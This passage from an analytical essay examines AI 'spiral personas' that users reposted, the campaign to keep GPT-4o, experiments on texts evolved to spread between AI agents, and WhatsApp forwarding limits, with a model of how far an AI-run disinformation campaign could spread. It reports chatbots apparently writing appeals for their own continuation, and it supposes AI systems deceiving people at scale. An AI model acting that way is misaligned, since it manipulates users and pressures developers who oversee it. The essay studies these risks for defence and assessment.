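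Users also copied messages between two chatbots so that they could talk to each other. One of these exchanges switched to base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of characters people can't easily read. The users probably no longer knew what they were posting. Lopez decoded the messages and found rules against violence and a plan for recruiting people. A person can evidently pass on a message without believing or even reading it, although nothing in Lopez's account indicates that anyone followed the plan.

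### 115 cases and a figure of 30%

Lopez searched by hand through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and had recorded 115 cases by September 2025. Few users had published full transcripts, so the evidence is mainly what users chose to post. Lopez listed factors that seemed to make people susceptible, including heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism, but did not compare these users with other people on Reddit.

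In the comments on the post, Lopez estimated the true number of cases at between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Loupia (2026), in *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA*, reports that Lopez counted about 10,000 in 2025 across Reddit, Discord, LinkedIn, Substack and X. This count is within the earlier range and may also be an estimate. Using Lopez's figure of 190 million daily ChatGPT users, 10,000 would be only about one in 19,000 of them.

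The number of people affected could be far higher if most of them never posted. One commenter noted that most internet users write little or nothing online and thought a million cases was possible. Lopez's lower estimate makes more sense if the personas are good at getting people to post, but a sample of only people who posted can't show how good they are at it.

Lopez also reports that about 30% of cases led to a "project", which sounds like a measure of contagiousness. The figure comes from CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), which Lopez wrote six months after the original post, and the article doesn't give the number of cases behind the percentage. The original post gives no percentage and calls projects "a very consistent development", which is hard to reconcile with 30%. A figure of about 30% appears in the comments on that post, but it refers to the share of accounts that were new. If the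 30% in *Parasitic AI* applies to the 115 recorded cases, it represents about 35 people.

This figure doesn't measure transmissibility, because a project could be a personal website, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights rather than a set of prompts for strangers. Nobody knows how many people saw the prompts, and the audience may have been small. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), a blog post based on reporting by The Verge, notes that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement. Some of their owners seemed to be writing for future models' training data rather than for people.

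### Did users catch it from each other?

Nobody has measured a reproduction number (R) for spiral personas. According to CivAI, the behaviour in Lopez's account usually seemed to appear without a prompt from another user. In the formula for total spreaders, S / (1 − R), these spontaneous cases are S, so their share of the total is 1 − R. If they made up more than half of all cases, R was below 0.5.

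This is a rough upper limit based on one person's impression. Some users may have seen someone else's text and forgotten it or not mentioned it. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with someone else's prompt. But people who share transcripts may also be the most likely to collect prompts.

The timing also suggests a common source. Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025, then a few, then a sudden rise at the beginning of April, days after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March. Spread from person to person usually builds up over several rounds, while a change to a model reaches all its users at about the same time. The early wave therefore looks more like the effect of GPT-4o on many users at once than like spread between users. A memory feature that OpenAI introduced on 10 April came too late to explain the start of the rise, though it may have helped to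 keep the characters going. Some users were upset to find other people publishing insights that they thought they had reached privately with their own chatbot.

Separate conversations can produce very similar characters because the models share tendencies. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, had a language model write texts designed to spread from one AI agent to another, then repeatedly kept and altered the texts that spread best. Themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 99% of the successful texts, but also in 96% of the texts the model wrote from scratch, before any selection. The figure was 53% with more neutral instructions, so part of the effect came from the wording of the request. Two users whose chatbots produce similar mystical language therefore needn't have copied it from each other.

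In the same experiments, agents that had copied a text into their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, and agents that had saved it in another file did so in 17%. At 55%, R exceeds 1 if each agent meets two others. However, the texts were purpose-made, and the setting was highly simplified, with no human users. In an imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, text alone failed to spread. The researchers also found no very successful case on the real Moltbook, and they describe the risk as "real but currently limited".

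### What the parasite comparison predicts

Lopez compared the relationship between persona and user to parasitism in cases where it harmed the user. In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas took the comparison further and considered what biologists would expect to happen next if it were accurate. He argues that the pattern of text is what reproduces, and that the persona is more like a symptom.

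If two texts produce equally kind characters but only one leads users to post it widely, then after several rounds most of the characters people meet will come from that text. Luck letters spread the same way, and the ones that survived were those that still asked for copies. A persona could therefore express only goodwill and still belong to a pattern that spreads aggressively and harms people. Characters that seem to suffer might spread especially well because users want to help them. Even if a persona were sincere, we could infer little from that about which patterns are likely to spread.

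Douglas also expects how much harm a pattern does to depend on how it spreads. A persona that relies on one long relationship does best if its user stays well enough to keep talking. A text that spreads through public posts depends on the user only until the post is up. The user's health matters even less for a pattern that spreads through the training data of future models.

Douglas derived four predictions from this. The most testable was that distinct variants would develop for different routes and audiences, and Douglas set late 2026 as the time to check it. If the phenomenon still looked uniform by then, Douglas wrote, that would be evidence against strong selection. In August 2026, Loupia was still describing a single belief, centred on AI consciousness and rights, on five platforms. Douglas added that personas using several routes at once would also count against the theory. Some personas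 in Lopez's original cases seem to have done this, since their users kept up a relationship with them, posted on Reddit and wrote manifestos for future training data. The prediction has probably failed so far, though nobody appears to have compared variants systematically.

Douglas also expected behaviour that helps a pattern spread, such as asking for continuity or AI rights, to last longer than decorative features such as spirals. Interest in AI rights has lasted, but so have the spirals. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the spiral as having taken "centre stage" in many of these communities, but it cites Lopez's 2025 work for this, so it may not be new evidence. Douglas allowed that the imagery might be useful in itself. The agent experiments lend this some support, since texts without the mystical themes generally spread less well, although a few spread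 well.

Douglas predicted that if developers tried to suppress the personas, subtler ones would emerge within months. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and a commenter on Douglas's post wrote that new cases at scale seemed to have ended with it. According to Loupia's headline, the belief is gaining followers, but the figure of 10,000 is for 2025, so it can't show a trend after the retirement. In the agent experiments, adding a short warning to the agents' instructions stopped almost all spread, and the researchers failed to evolve texts that could get past it. Douglas's prediction is difficult to disprove, though, because a well-disguised persona might escape notice.

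The last prediction was that cases would increasingly be either very mild or very harmful. There seem to be no published figures on severity over time, so we can't check this prediction.

Douglas warned that if the phenomenon stayed small, there might be too few generations for selection to have much effect. This reasonable caveat also weakens the case for the comparison. If most of the personas came directly from GPT-4o, changes to the model explain more than competition between texts does. The commenter who thought that new cases had largely ended with GPT-4o proposed that training that rewards engagement could teach a model to produce vaguely spiritual language for users who respond to it, without any text having to spread.

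### Were the users deceived?

The commenter nostalgebraist objected that Lopez's post described users as delusional without explaining what they wrongly believed. People who think a conscious being is in trouble may post its messages out of kindness. They might be mistaken, but their behaviour would be voluntary and quite easy to understand. nostalgebraist compared the post to an account of Christianity that describes how believers distribute the Bible but not what is in it.

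Lopez replied that discussing individual delusions could expose strangers to hostility, and that many cases were borderline. Lopez also argued that good intentions don't rule out parasitism, since a parasite could make its host feel happy and eager to share it. One passage in the post now reads "false beliefs" where it apparently used to read "delusional beliefs".

Privacy is a good reason to leave out names and quotations, but Lopez could still have given an anonymous count of harms. Lopez reported trying to write that most cases were not harmful and being unable to do so honestly. Without a count, readers can't tell whether they would agree.

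Another commenter preferred to study how the texts spread without discussing beliefs, because a text claiming that AI is conscious can spread whether or not the claim is true. nostalgebraist replied that nobody can predict which texts will spread without knowing why people choose to post them. That seems right, because the same text might persuade one reader, amuse another and bore most of the rest, and they would then behave very differently.

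Some users may have been role-playing, making art or experimenting. One wrote on Reddit, "We are being used as copy and paste bots", followed by a laughing emoji. Someone who posts in that spirit isn't an unwitting spreader. Others were clearly sincere. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes users who came to believe that they had supernatural powers or had invented a way to see the future, and AI sentience was a theme in many of their conversations. But the study covers only people in delusional spirals, so it can't show what proportion of the people posting about spiral personas believed what they posted.

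People also disagree about where the ideas came from. One commenter thought the chatbots amplified half-formed ideas their users already had. Lopez doubted this, partly because users' own ideas would probably have resembled familiar stories about AI more closely. Lopez accepted, however, that a prompt might transmit very little information and merely trigger a character the model was already prone to produce.

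### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, and the company brought it back within days. An OpenAI employee known as roon wrote that many of the messages asking for its return were "clearly written by 4o". Lopez at first attributed the campaign's success to luck but became less sure, and warned that future models would learn from their training data that such appeals can work.

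But people who like a chatbot tend to use it for writing, so they would naturally use it to write a complaint. No published evidence shows that GPT-4o suggested the campaign. A complaint to OpenAI doesn't recruit anyone either, although keeping the model available allows more cases to start.

Emotional attachment was only one of the campaigners' motives. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of a personal bond in 402 of the 1,482 posts it examined (27%). Some of the other users had built their work around GPT-4o or objected to losing the right to choose a model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the campaign as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost capabilities, but that interpretation would fit only some of these users.

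In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) studied the campaign on a larger scale, collecting 61,846 posts with its hashtag from 6,270 accounts on X between August 2025 and March 2026. About 40% of the posts that Wu could analyse gave an explicit reason for keeping the model, and a post could give two. Of these posts, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Wu used the AI model GPT-4o mini to classify the posts, so the percentages are approximate.

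The average account posted almost ten times, so a fairly small group produced much of the activity. Because Wu left out replies and reposts, the study can't show whether campaigners recruited each other.

Supporters were still campaigning eight months after the model's final removal from ChatGPT. They were asking OpenAI to publish the weights, the trained numbers that make the model work, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). People also campaign for products that have no persona to befriend, so this persistence may not be evidence of unusual influence. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), a petition against the planned removal of some voice features, mainly cites their value for work, education and accessibility.

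Some of the people campaigning for GPT-4o were probably repeating a persona's false claims about itself, while others preferred the product. No study has established how many of the 6,270 accounts belonged to people whom a chatbot had persuaded to spread it, but counting all of them would be badly wrong.

### A campaign without a campaigner

OpenAI made several changes that could have reduced the number of new spiral personas. According to Wu, it withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and later listed lower emotional reliance on the chatbot among GPT-5's improvements. In September 2025, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch away from the user's chosen model during emotional conversations. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said that any of these changes was a response to spiral personas.

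About half of the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting about spirals after August 2025. The temporary removal of GPT-4o may have contributed, but the model soon returned, and people often lose interest in online communities anyway. No study published in 2026 seems to have measured how common the pattern was before or after the changes.

A human operator chooses a message, looks for people to carry it and can change tactics when a platform intervenes. Spiral personas apparently had no such planner. Their seeds came from ordinary conversations, so the number of seeds depended on how many people used the model and how readily it produced these characters. If R was below 0.5, sharing between users at most doubled the number of cases. The developer could therefore prevent most new cases by changing a single model, and the change would reach every user at once. An operator who lost access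 to one model could move to another. (Developers can't withdraw copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so a similar character in one of those would be harder to stop.)

Revealing the source would also have less effect. An activist might abandon a rally after learning that a Russian company had organised it, but people who post on behalf of a spiral persona already know that an AI wrote the text. If they are mistaken, it is about what the AI is. One user believed for six months that ChatGPT might be conscious, then changed their mind after a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, challenged the story. Others stopped believing when their chatbot told an obvious lie. Investigators looking for a hidden operator would mostly find real people using their own accounts, and many of these people sign their posts with both their own name and the chatbot's.

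## Do forwarding limits stop this kind of spread?

Retiring a model doesn't let its developer recall a false warning that friends are already sending to each other, but messaging services can still make each further step slower or more awkward. A *forwarding limit* is a platform rule that caps how many chats a message can be forwarded to at once. It acts on the fan-out, r, in the formula R = λ × r.

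WhatsApp relies on these limits because it encrypts messages and so can only restrict how they travel. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella explain in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* that even the company can't read what its users send, so it can't search for false claims and remove them.

### From 256 chats to one

WhatsApp cut its forwarding limit from 256 chats to 20 and then to five, according to *Limiting message forwarding on WhatsApp helped slow disinformation* (Chen, 2019). The limit of 20 began as a test in July 2018. Poynter (2018) reported that rumours had by then contributed to roughly a dozen deaths from mob violence in India since May. In India, WhatsApp set the limit at five chats and removed the quick forward button next to photos and videos. It extended the five-chat limit worldwide on 21 January 2019, according to an update to WhatsApp's *More changes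 to forwarding* (2018).

In April 2020, WhatsApp added a stricter limit for messages labelled "Forwarded many times", which people can forward to only one chat at a time. WhatsApp's *How to prevent the spread of misinformation* explains that a message gets this label and a double arrow once it has passed through a chain of five or more chats. In November 2022, BuzzFeed News reported that people could now send any forwarded message to only one group at a time, instead of five.

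The forwarding rules don't appear to have changed since then, but the limit on group size has grown. It was 256 members in 2019 and had reached 1,024 by November 2026, when WhatsApp began raising it to 1,500, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out larger group chats with 1500 members* (2026).

### What the company measured

Total forwards on WhatsApp fell 25% worldwide after the earlier limits. If everyone had been using the full allowance of 20 chats, a limit of five would have cut forwards by at least 75%. Most people were probably forwarding to only a few chats, or forwarded the message again when they wanted to reach more.

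The one-chat rule seems to have had a larger effect. WhatsApp said the number of highly forwarded messages fell by 70% within about two weeks, in a statement quoted in The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). But WhatsApp introduced the rule after what it called a significant increase in forwarding, so some of the fall might have happened without the rule.

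Even if the rule caused the whole fall, we can't work out how much it reduced fan-out, because each forward it prevented also prevented any later forwards that would have followed. In the branching model, a 70% fall in the number of copies would take a 19% cut in fan-out if R was 0.9 among people who received these messages, but a 64% cut if R was 0.25.

The company's figures also don't separate false messages from true ones. Liu and colleagues had a professional fact-checker examine 2,019 items labelled "Forwarded many times" in Indian groups. The fact-checker classified 401 (20%) as misinformation, 111 as hate speech and 116 as propaganda. Most of the others were ordinary content such as advertising, religious messages and "good morning" greetings. If the one-chat rule reduced every kind of message by the same proportion in a similar mix, about four in five of the messages it prevented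 were not misinformation. The figures don't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed, either.

### How many messages reach the strictest limit?

The one-chat rule applies only after people have forwarded a message several times, and most forwarded messages don't get that far. Liu and colleagues analysed more than five million messages from 5,953 groups in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, collected from October 2023 to June 2024. WhatsApp attaches to each message a count of how many times people have forwarded it.

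| Times forwarded | Messages | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 803,607 | |
| 2 | 179,204 | 22% |
| 3 | 70,262 | 39% |
| 4 | 34,192 | 49% |
| 5 or more | 74,037 | |

Only about one in 16 forwarded messages had reached the stricter limit. If the sampled groups are typical of the chats that messages pass through, the percentages in the last column are rough estimates of R at successive steps. The last row is consistent with an R of about 0.68 at later steps. So R appears to have been below 1 throughout, but higher among messages that had already been forwarded more times, presumably because the messages people were less likely to forward had already stopped spreading.

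These figures are averages over many messages, so a particular message could have had an R above 1. They were also measured with the limits already in force, and the sample leaves out one-to-one chats.

The one-chat rule would make almost no difference to a campaign with a low R. If R is 0.25, only about one spreader in 1,000 is five or more steps from a seed, because 0.25 to the fifth power is about 0.001. That share is 3% at an R of 0.5 and 59% at 0.9. The rule therefore mostly restricts the messages most likely to spread by themselves, which is a sensible design, but it does much less to limit a campaign that gets most of its reach from seeds.

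Long chains are also only a weak sign of falsehood. Liu and colleagues estimated the full cascades from the part they could see, assuming they had sampled about 2% of groups. By their estimates, misinformation branched 3.68 ways at each step and went 4.86 steps deep on average, compared with 3.47 and 4.77 for ordinary viral messages. The differences were statistically significant but too small for a rule based on depth to separate true messages from false ones. They do add up over several steps, and a tree with the misinformation figures would include about 45% more groups than one with the ordinary figures.

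### A model in which everyone eventually forwards

The best-known test of forwarding limits is a simulation by Melo, Vieira and colleagues in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019). They joined public political WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and recorded posts for about two and a half months around each country's election. The data covered 414 groups with 17,465 users in Brazil, 5,839 groups with 362,739 users in India, and 217 groups with 8,388 users in Indonesia.

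The researchers linked any two groups that had a member in common. In all three countries, it took only about three steps on average to get from one group to another. They then simulated a false message spreading through the largest connected set of groups, with each user in one of three states:

- **Susceptible:** the user has not yet seen the message.
- **Exposed:** the user has received it in a group but has not shared it.
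- **Infected:** the user shares it with other groups.

The simulation started with one randomly chosen infected user. When an infected user shared the message, it went to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups, depending on the forwarding limit, and everyone in those groups became exposed. Exposed users could then become infected and share it too. In the main runs, the researchers set the probabilities of sharing and of becoming infected at 10% each.

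With those settings, the message reached the whole network within about 60 rounds under every limit. Across a wide range of probabilities, low limits slowed the spread by about a factor of ten, and a limit of five groups slowed it by up to a factor of 100 compared with a limit of 256. The researchers concluded that limits delay a highly viral message but don't keep it from reaching the whole network.

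The second half of that conclusion follows largely from how the model works. Infected users stay infected, and exposed users keep getting new chances to become infected. With a 10% chance in each round, someone who stays exposed for 60 rounds has a 99.8% chance of infection, so transmissibility is effectively close to 100%, compared with 8.4% in the newsletter campaigns. Under these rules, a message eventually infects everyone in a connected network, and a limit can change only how long that takes. Melo and colleagues could therefore calculate the time to infect everyone even when they set the probability of sharing at 0.1%.

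Real images spread very differently. About 80% of those in the data appeared only once, and only a small share reached more than 100 groups.

### Adding a time limit

A second version of the model is more informative because people eventually lose interest in the message, and all sharing stops after a fixed number of rounds. A message that lasted 100 rounds reached more than half of the users, and nearly everyone shared one that lasted 150. Shorter-lived messages reached fewer people. In this version, a delay can reduce the final total because a slower message may expire before it gets far. The paper reports these results only for a limit of five, so we can't tell how much further the message would have spread with a limit of 20 or 256.

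The researchers also ran the model with time measured in minutes instead of rounds, using delays based partly on the real data. In India, one set of delays exposed 60% of users within 200 minutes. In Brazil, the fastest version infected about half of users in two days, and in Indonesia it took more than two weeks to infect 80%. All of these runs used a forwarding limit of five.

Only about a fifth of all images were shared at least twice, and 80% of those lasted no more than two days, so roughly 4% of all images were still appearing after that. In two days, an image could reach most of the Indian network but not most of the Indonesian one. The Indian delays may be misleading, though, because the researchers found more automated, spam-like posting in India.

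The short lifetimes also can't show whether forwarding limits work. An image may disappear after two days because people have lost interest, in which case slowing the spread would reduce its reach. But it may also disappear because R was low and the last few recipients didn't forward it, in which case it was going to die out whatever the limit was.

### When a limit stops a message

On WhatsApp, one forward can reach a whole group, so fan-out is the number of chats a person forwards the message to, multiplied by the number of people who see it in each chat. Suppose each chat has 20 readers who are new to the message, and every spreader forwards it once to as many chats as the limit allows. The table shows R for three invented messages.

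| Transmissibility (λ) | Limit of 20 chats | Limit of five | Limit of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2% | 8 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 6% | 24 | 6 | 1.2 |

The limit of five stops the first message from growing by itself, but only the limit of one stops the second. The third would keep growing even under the limit of one, until there were too few new people left to reach.

A limit of five still slows the second message. Starting from one seed, the message takes seven rounds to reach more than a million new spreaders per round when R is 8, and 20 rounds when R is 2. If each round takes a day, fact-checkers have nearly three weeks to respond instead of one. If people lose interest after ten rounds, an R of 2 produces only about 2,000 spreaders in total, so the delay is almost as good as stopping the message.

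But an operator with many seeds can cancel this advantage. With 10,000 seeds and an R of 2, the seventh round produces 1.28 million new spreaders. The operator has in effect skipped the first 13 rounds, when an ordinary rumour would be small and slow. Delay is therefore less useful against an automated campaign than against a hoax that one person starts.

The limits probably reduce spread less than in the example, because many people would never have forwarded a message to the maximum number of chats. A person who sends a warning to two family chats would do the same whether the limit was 20 or five.

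### Repeated forwards and larger groups

WhatsApp limits how many chats a user can forward a message to at once, but the user can repeat the action to reach more. Mass forwarding now takes "a lot more repetitive manual effort" (MacRumors, 2020). That effort often discourages people who forward things casually, as most people who spread a rumour in good faith probably do. It is less likely to discourage someone who is frightened for their family, and least likely to discourage an organised group.

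Some political parties have that kind of organisation. Amit Shah, India's home affairs minister, said in 2018 that his party had 3.2 million people in its WhatsApp groups, according to BuzzFeed News. With a maximum of 256 members per group, that would take at least 12,500 groups. Forwarding to five chats at a time, the party could reach every group in 2,500 actions, which is a lot for one person but not for volunteers across the country. If those volunteers believed a false claim, they could spread it widely without a long chain of forwards.

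Large groups let each forward reach more people. PhoneArena's *WhatsApp expands message forwarding limit worldwide to contain spread of fake news* pointed out that when the limit was five chats and groups had up to 256 members, one user could in theory send a message to 1,280 people at once. Where the new maximum is available, a single group can have 1,500 members, so one forward to a full group reaches more people than five forwards could in 2019.

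Few groups are that big, but a message can spread through much smaller ones. The median group in the Indian data had 104 members. If Maria forwards a warning to one such group and all 103 others read it, R reaches 1 when one of them forwards it to a new group. In practice, some members would ignore the message and others would already have seen it elsewhere, so the threshold would be higher, but still far below the 20% needed when each person told five friends.

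WhatsApp's Communities feature, which places several groups under one heading, also lets administrators post to a shared announcement group, which now holds up to 2,000 members. David Nemer, a media researcher at the University of Virginia, asked BuzzFeed News what the point of forwarding limits was if a single announcement could reach far more people than a forward. Only administrators can post announcements, so this matters mainly if the deceived person runs a community, such as one for a school or neighbourhood.

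### Copies without a history

The stricter limits depend on how many times a message has already been forwarded, and that count starts at zero when someone writes or uploads the message anew. People do this innocently, for example when they save a picture and send it later. A limit on forwarding could also encourage people to copy and paste, as Facebook users did before they had a share button.

*Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil. It found that 59% of the duplicates of content WhatsApp had labelled "Forwarded many times" lacked the label. Some of these may have been copies from earlier in a chain. But the study also found that users could easily get around the restrictions, so the 70% fall in highly forwarded messages may overstate the fall in the underlying content.

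### Prompts and reshare limits elsewhere

Other platforms have tried to make people less likely to share a post, instead of limiting how many people they can send it to. In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Twitter began encouraging people to add a comment when they retweeted. The company reported the next month that retweets had fallen by 23% and posts quoting another tweet had risen by 26%. Total sharing fell by 20%.

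Twitter said 45% of the additional quote tweets contained only a one-word affirmation, so the prompt seems to have worked mainly by adding a step to sharing, rather than by making people think carefully. The company ended the prompt that December.

A fall of 20% has a modest effect on a typical post. In the 2011 and 2012 Twitter data, it would have lowered R from about 0.23 to 0.19. The same proportional drop would matter far more near the threshold, where it would cut an R of 0.9 to about 0.75 and the total from ten spreaders per seed to about four. However, the people who share a very contagious message may be the least willing to let a prompt stop them.

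Twitter also tested a prompt that asked people whether they wanted to open an article before retweeting it. In September 2020, it reported that people who saw the prompt opened articles 40% more often. The prompt could help when a misleading headline sits above an accurate article, but it could backfire when the article itself is persuasive propaganda, like the GPT-3 articles described earlier.

Facebook's researchers found that links and photos that reached users through a reshare of a reshare were about four times as likely to be misinformation as links and photos in general, according to internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. Repeated resharing is therefore a useful warning sign, but most posts that spread this way could still be harmless. If 1% of all posts were misinformation, 4% of the repeatedly reshared ones would be, and a rule against resharing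 them further would affect 24 harmless posts for each false one.

The strongest experiment on reshares, reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), also took place on Facebook. The researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of consenting American users for three months around the 2020 election. These users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, clicked on less partisan news, and knew less about current events. The researchers detected no effect on political polarisation or individual attitudes.

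This is good evidence that removing reshares reduces what a person sees, and a reason to doubt that it quickly changes what they think. It is weak evidence about R because only the participants' feeds changed. Their friends continued to see and share posts as usual, so the experiment couldn't show what would happen to a cascade if a platform removed reshares for everyone. The experiment also measured broad political attitudes, and many people could believe a false warning about tap water without becoming more polarised.

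### When every recipient gets a different version

An AI system could give each of 10,000 seeds a different version of the tap water story. Limits that depend on recognising a known message would then fail first. *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (2020) proposes limiting the forwarding of images that fact-checkers have already found to be false, but acknowledges that this helps only to a certain degree and relies on the work of outside experts. If everyone forwards the same picture, one check can affect the whole campaign. But with 10,000 versions and an R of 0.5, each version has only two spreaders on average, counting the seed, so recognising one version would stop almost none of the spread.

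Matching tools can allow for small changes, such as a cropped image, but a completely rewritten message is much harder to match. Limits that apply to every message don't depend on matching.

| Brake | What triggers it | If each recipient gets a fresh version |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction on a known falsehood | A match with content that fact-checkers have examined | Misses most versions |
| One chat for highly forwarded messages | A chain of five or more chats | Works only on versions that people forward that far |
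| Five chats at once | Any forward | Works as before |
| Prompt before sharing | Any share | Works as before |
| Smaller groups | Any message to a group | Works as before |
| Cap on unanswered messages | How the sender behaves | Works, but exempts conversations |

The fresh versions matter less once people start forwarding them, because Tom receives the same text that Maria did and its forwarding count rises normally. But if the AI system also writes to Tom directly, that message has no forwarding chain to count. Tom has become another seed, and only limits on the sender can slow that step.

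In October 2025, WhatsApp began testing a monthly cap on messages to people who haven't replied, according to The Express Tribune's *WhatsApp to limit unanswered messages in spam crackdown* (2025). The cap applies to both individuals and businesses. The company was trying different caps in different countries and didn't disclose them. Under a related change described in Meta's *Upcoming changes to messaging limits*, all of a business's phone numbers share one limit, so adding a number no longer adds a separate allowance.

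These rules reduce the number of seeds but don't change R. An operator may have to contact many strangers for every seed, so a low cap per account could be a serious obstacle. But a message that gets a reply doesn't count towards the cap, as MacRumors' *WhatsApp Testing Message Limits to Combat Spam* (2025) explains. That exemption protects ordinary users but also favours the kind of long conversation that persuaded people most in the AI experiments. Under the same cap, an AI system that got replies from half of its contacts could approach twice as many people as a spammer who got none.

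## What should assessments of AI influence risk assume?

A cap on messages to strangers limits how many people an AI system can reach directly. Those people can still pass the messages on to others, so an assessment needs separate assumptions about first contact and onward sharing.

Suppose an AI-run campaign shows the false water warning to one million people across a large region, and 5% of them (50,000 seeds) start passing it on. Each spreader sends the warning to five people who haven't seen it. The scenarios differ only in R.

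| Scenario | R | Total spreaders | Reached through sharing | Total reach | Sharing's part of total reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low spread | 0.25 | about 66,700 | about 333,000 | 1.33 million | 25% |
| Medium spread | 0.5 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1.5 million | 33% |
| High spread | 0.9 | 500,000 | 2.5 million | 3.5 million | 71% |

If only 1% of the first audience started passing the warning on, every scenario would have a fifth as many spreaders. Total reach in the three scenarios would be 1.07 million, 1.1 million and 1.5 million.

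The 3.5 million total is much less reliable than the others. It would fall to about 1.7 million if one message in five went to someone who already had the warning, and rise to 10 million if strangers responded the same way friends do.

### How much comes from cheap contact?

Suppose that without AI the same budget would have reached 100,000 people directly. Cheaper contact then multiplies total reach by ten in every scenario, while sharing multiplies the direct audience by 1.33, 1.5 or 3.5. Sharing would need an R of about 0.97 to match the tenfold gain.

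The tenfold saving is a guess, and cheaper contacts may also be less effective. If each AI contact were a tenth as likely to produce a spreader, the operator could reach ten times as many people directly on the same budget but would gain no extra spreaders.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Direct audience | 1 million | Chosen for the example |
| Share who start passing it on | 5% | A guess, since nobody has measured this for people an AI system contacts |
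| Fan-out | 5 | A guess between the newsletter campaigns (about 3) and the chain letters (about 20) |
| Low R | 0.25 | A measurement from the newsletter campaigns, close to the average for links on Twitter |
| Medium R | 0.5 | A guess, though some political tweets and petitions came close |
| High R | 0.9 | A guess, near the level of a few exceptional messages |
| Saving from AI | Tenfold | A guess |

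Even the measured R comes from a genuine offer that people made to their friends, but it is still the most reasonable central assumption. Assessments can use 0.5 for a subject people care about and 0.9 as a stress test.

### Reasons to expect more

An assessor who raises the measured R because people know their friends is probably counting the same advantage twice. Maria does know her friends better than any operator does, so she can mention baby formula to a new parent and leave it out when she writes to her brother. But the people in the newsletter campaigns could also choose whom to tell, and R was still 0.25.

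Human spreaders also remain after the AI accounts that recruited them are deleted. If a platform deletes every AI account just after the million contacts, Maria and the other seeds keep their own accounts. In the high-spread scenario, they start a chain of 450,000 recruits, half of whom join within about seven rounds, or about ten days at the average pace of the newsletter campaigns. In the low-spread scenario, the chain has only about 16,700 recruits, three-quarters of whom join in the first round. Late removal is therefore a serious problem only if R is high.

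An operator can also try many versions of a message. Suppose one of 100 versions has an R of 0.9 and the rest have an R of 0.25. If each version gets an equal share of the 50,000 seeds, the campaign ends with 71,000 spreaders instead of 66,700. Variety alone adds little, but it would matter much more if the operator could see which version was spreading and promote it more. Forwarding in private chats is also hard for an operator to observe, though.

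For harms that need only one success, such as a false report that moves a stock market, an assessment should also estimate the chance of at least one large cascade.

### The sceptics' case

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that people have overestimated the influence of generative AI on elections. One of its reasons is that any campaign must compete for attention with everything else people could be reading. Spending on the 2024 US election cycle exceeded $15 billion, so an AI campaign would face heavy competition.

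The scenarios count people the campaign reaches, but many of them might not pay attention. Suppose only one person in 100 agrees to a real conversation with the AI system and, as in the earlier worked example, 9.6% of those people become seeds. A million contacts would then produce 960 seeds instead of 50,000. Even at an R of 0.9, the total would be only 9,600 spreaders.

Real campaigns also persuade few people. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. The researchers who did the review ran nine more experiments, and the average effect was again zero. In another study, an eight-month advertising campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters had small effects on turnout.

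Commercial advertising has small effects too. In a review of 751 estimates, a 1% increase in advertising spending raised short-term sales by about 0.12% on average. If that relationship held over a much larger range, ten times as much spending would increase sales by only about 32%. The scenarios instead assume that ten times as many contacts produce ten times as many seeds.

That comparison is a little unfair to the scenarios, since an established brand would sell plenty without advertising, while a covert campaign has no seeds until it contacts somebody. But the warning about diminishing returns is still a good one, because the millionth person an operator finds will probably be less interested than the first thousand.

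Sceptics also argue that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. People who want to believe that an election was stolen can already find more articles on the subject than they could ever read. Another thousand written by an AI system may only replace what they would have shared anyway. In that case, counting the people who spread a campaign's articles would overstate the harm it added.

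### Where each side has an answer

The demand argument applies best to familiar political stories. Nobody in Maria's town was looking for claims about the water before the AI system made one up, so there were no existing claims for it to replace. A new and specific claim can also do harm before anyone has time to check it.

People's limited attention is a bigger obstacle for the operator than for Maria. Her friends will probably read a message from her, even if they would ignore the same message from a stranger. Limited attention therefore makes direct contact less productive, but it makes each person the operator deceives directly more valuable to the campaign.

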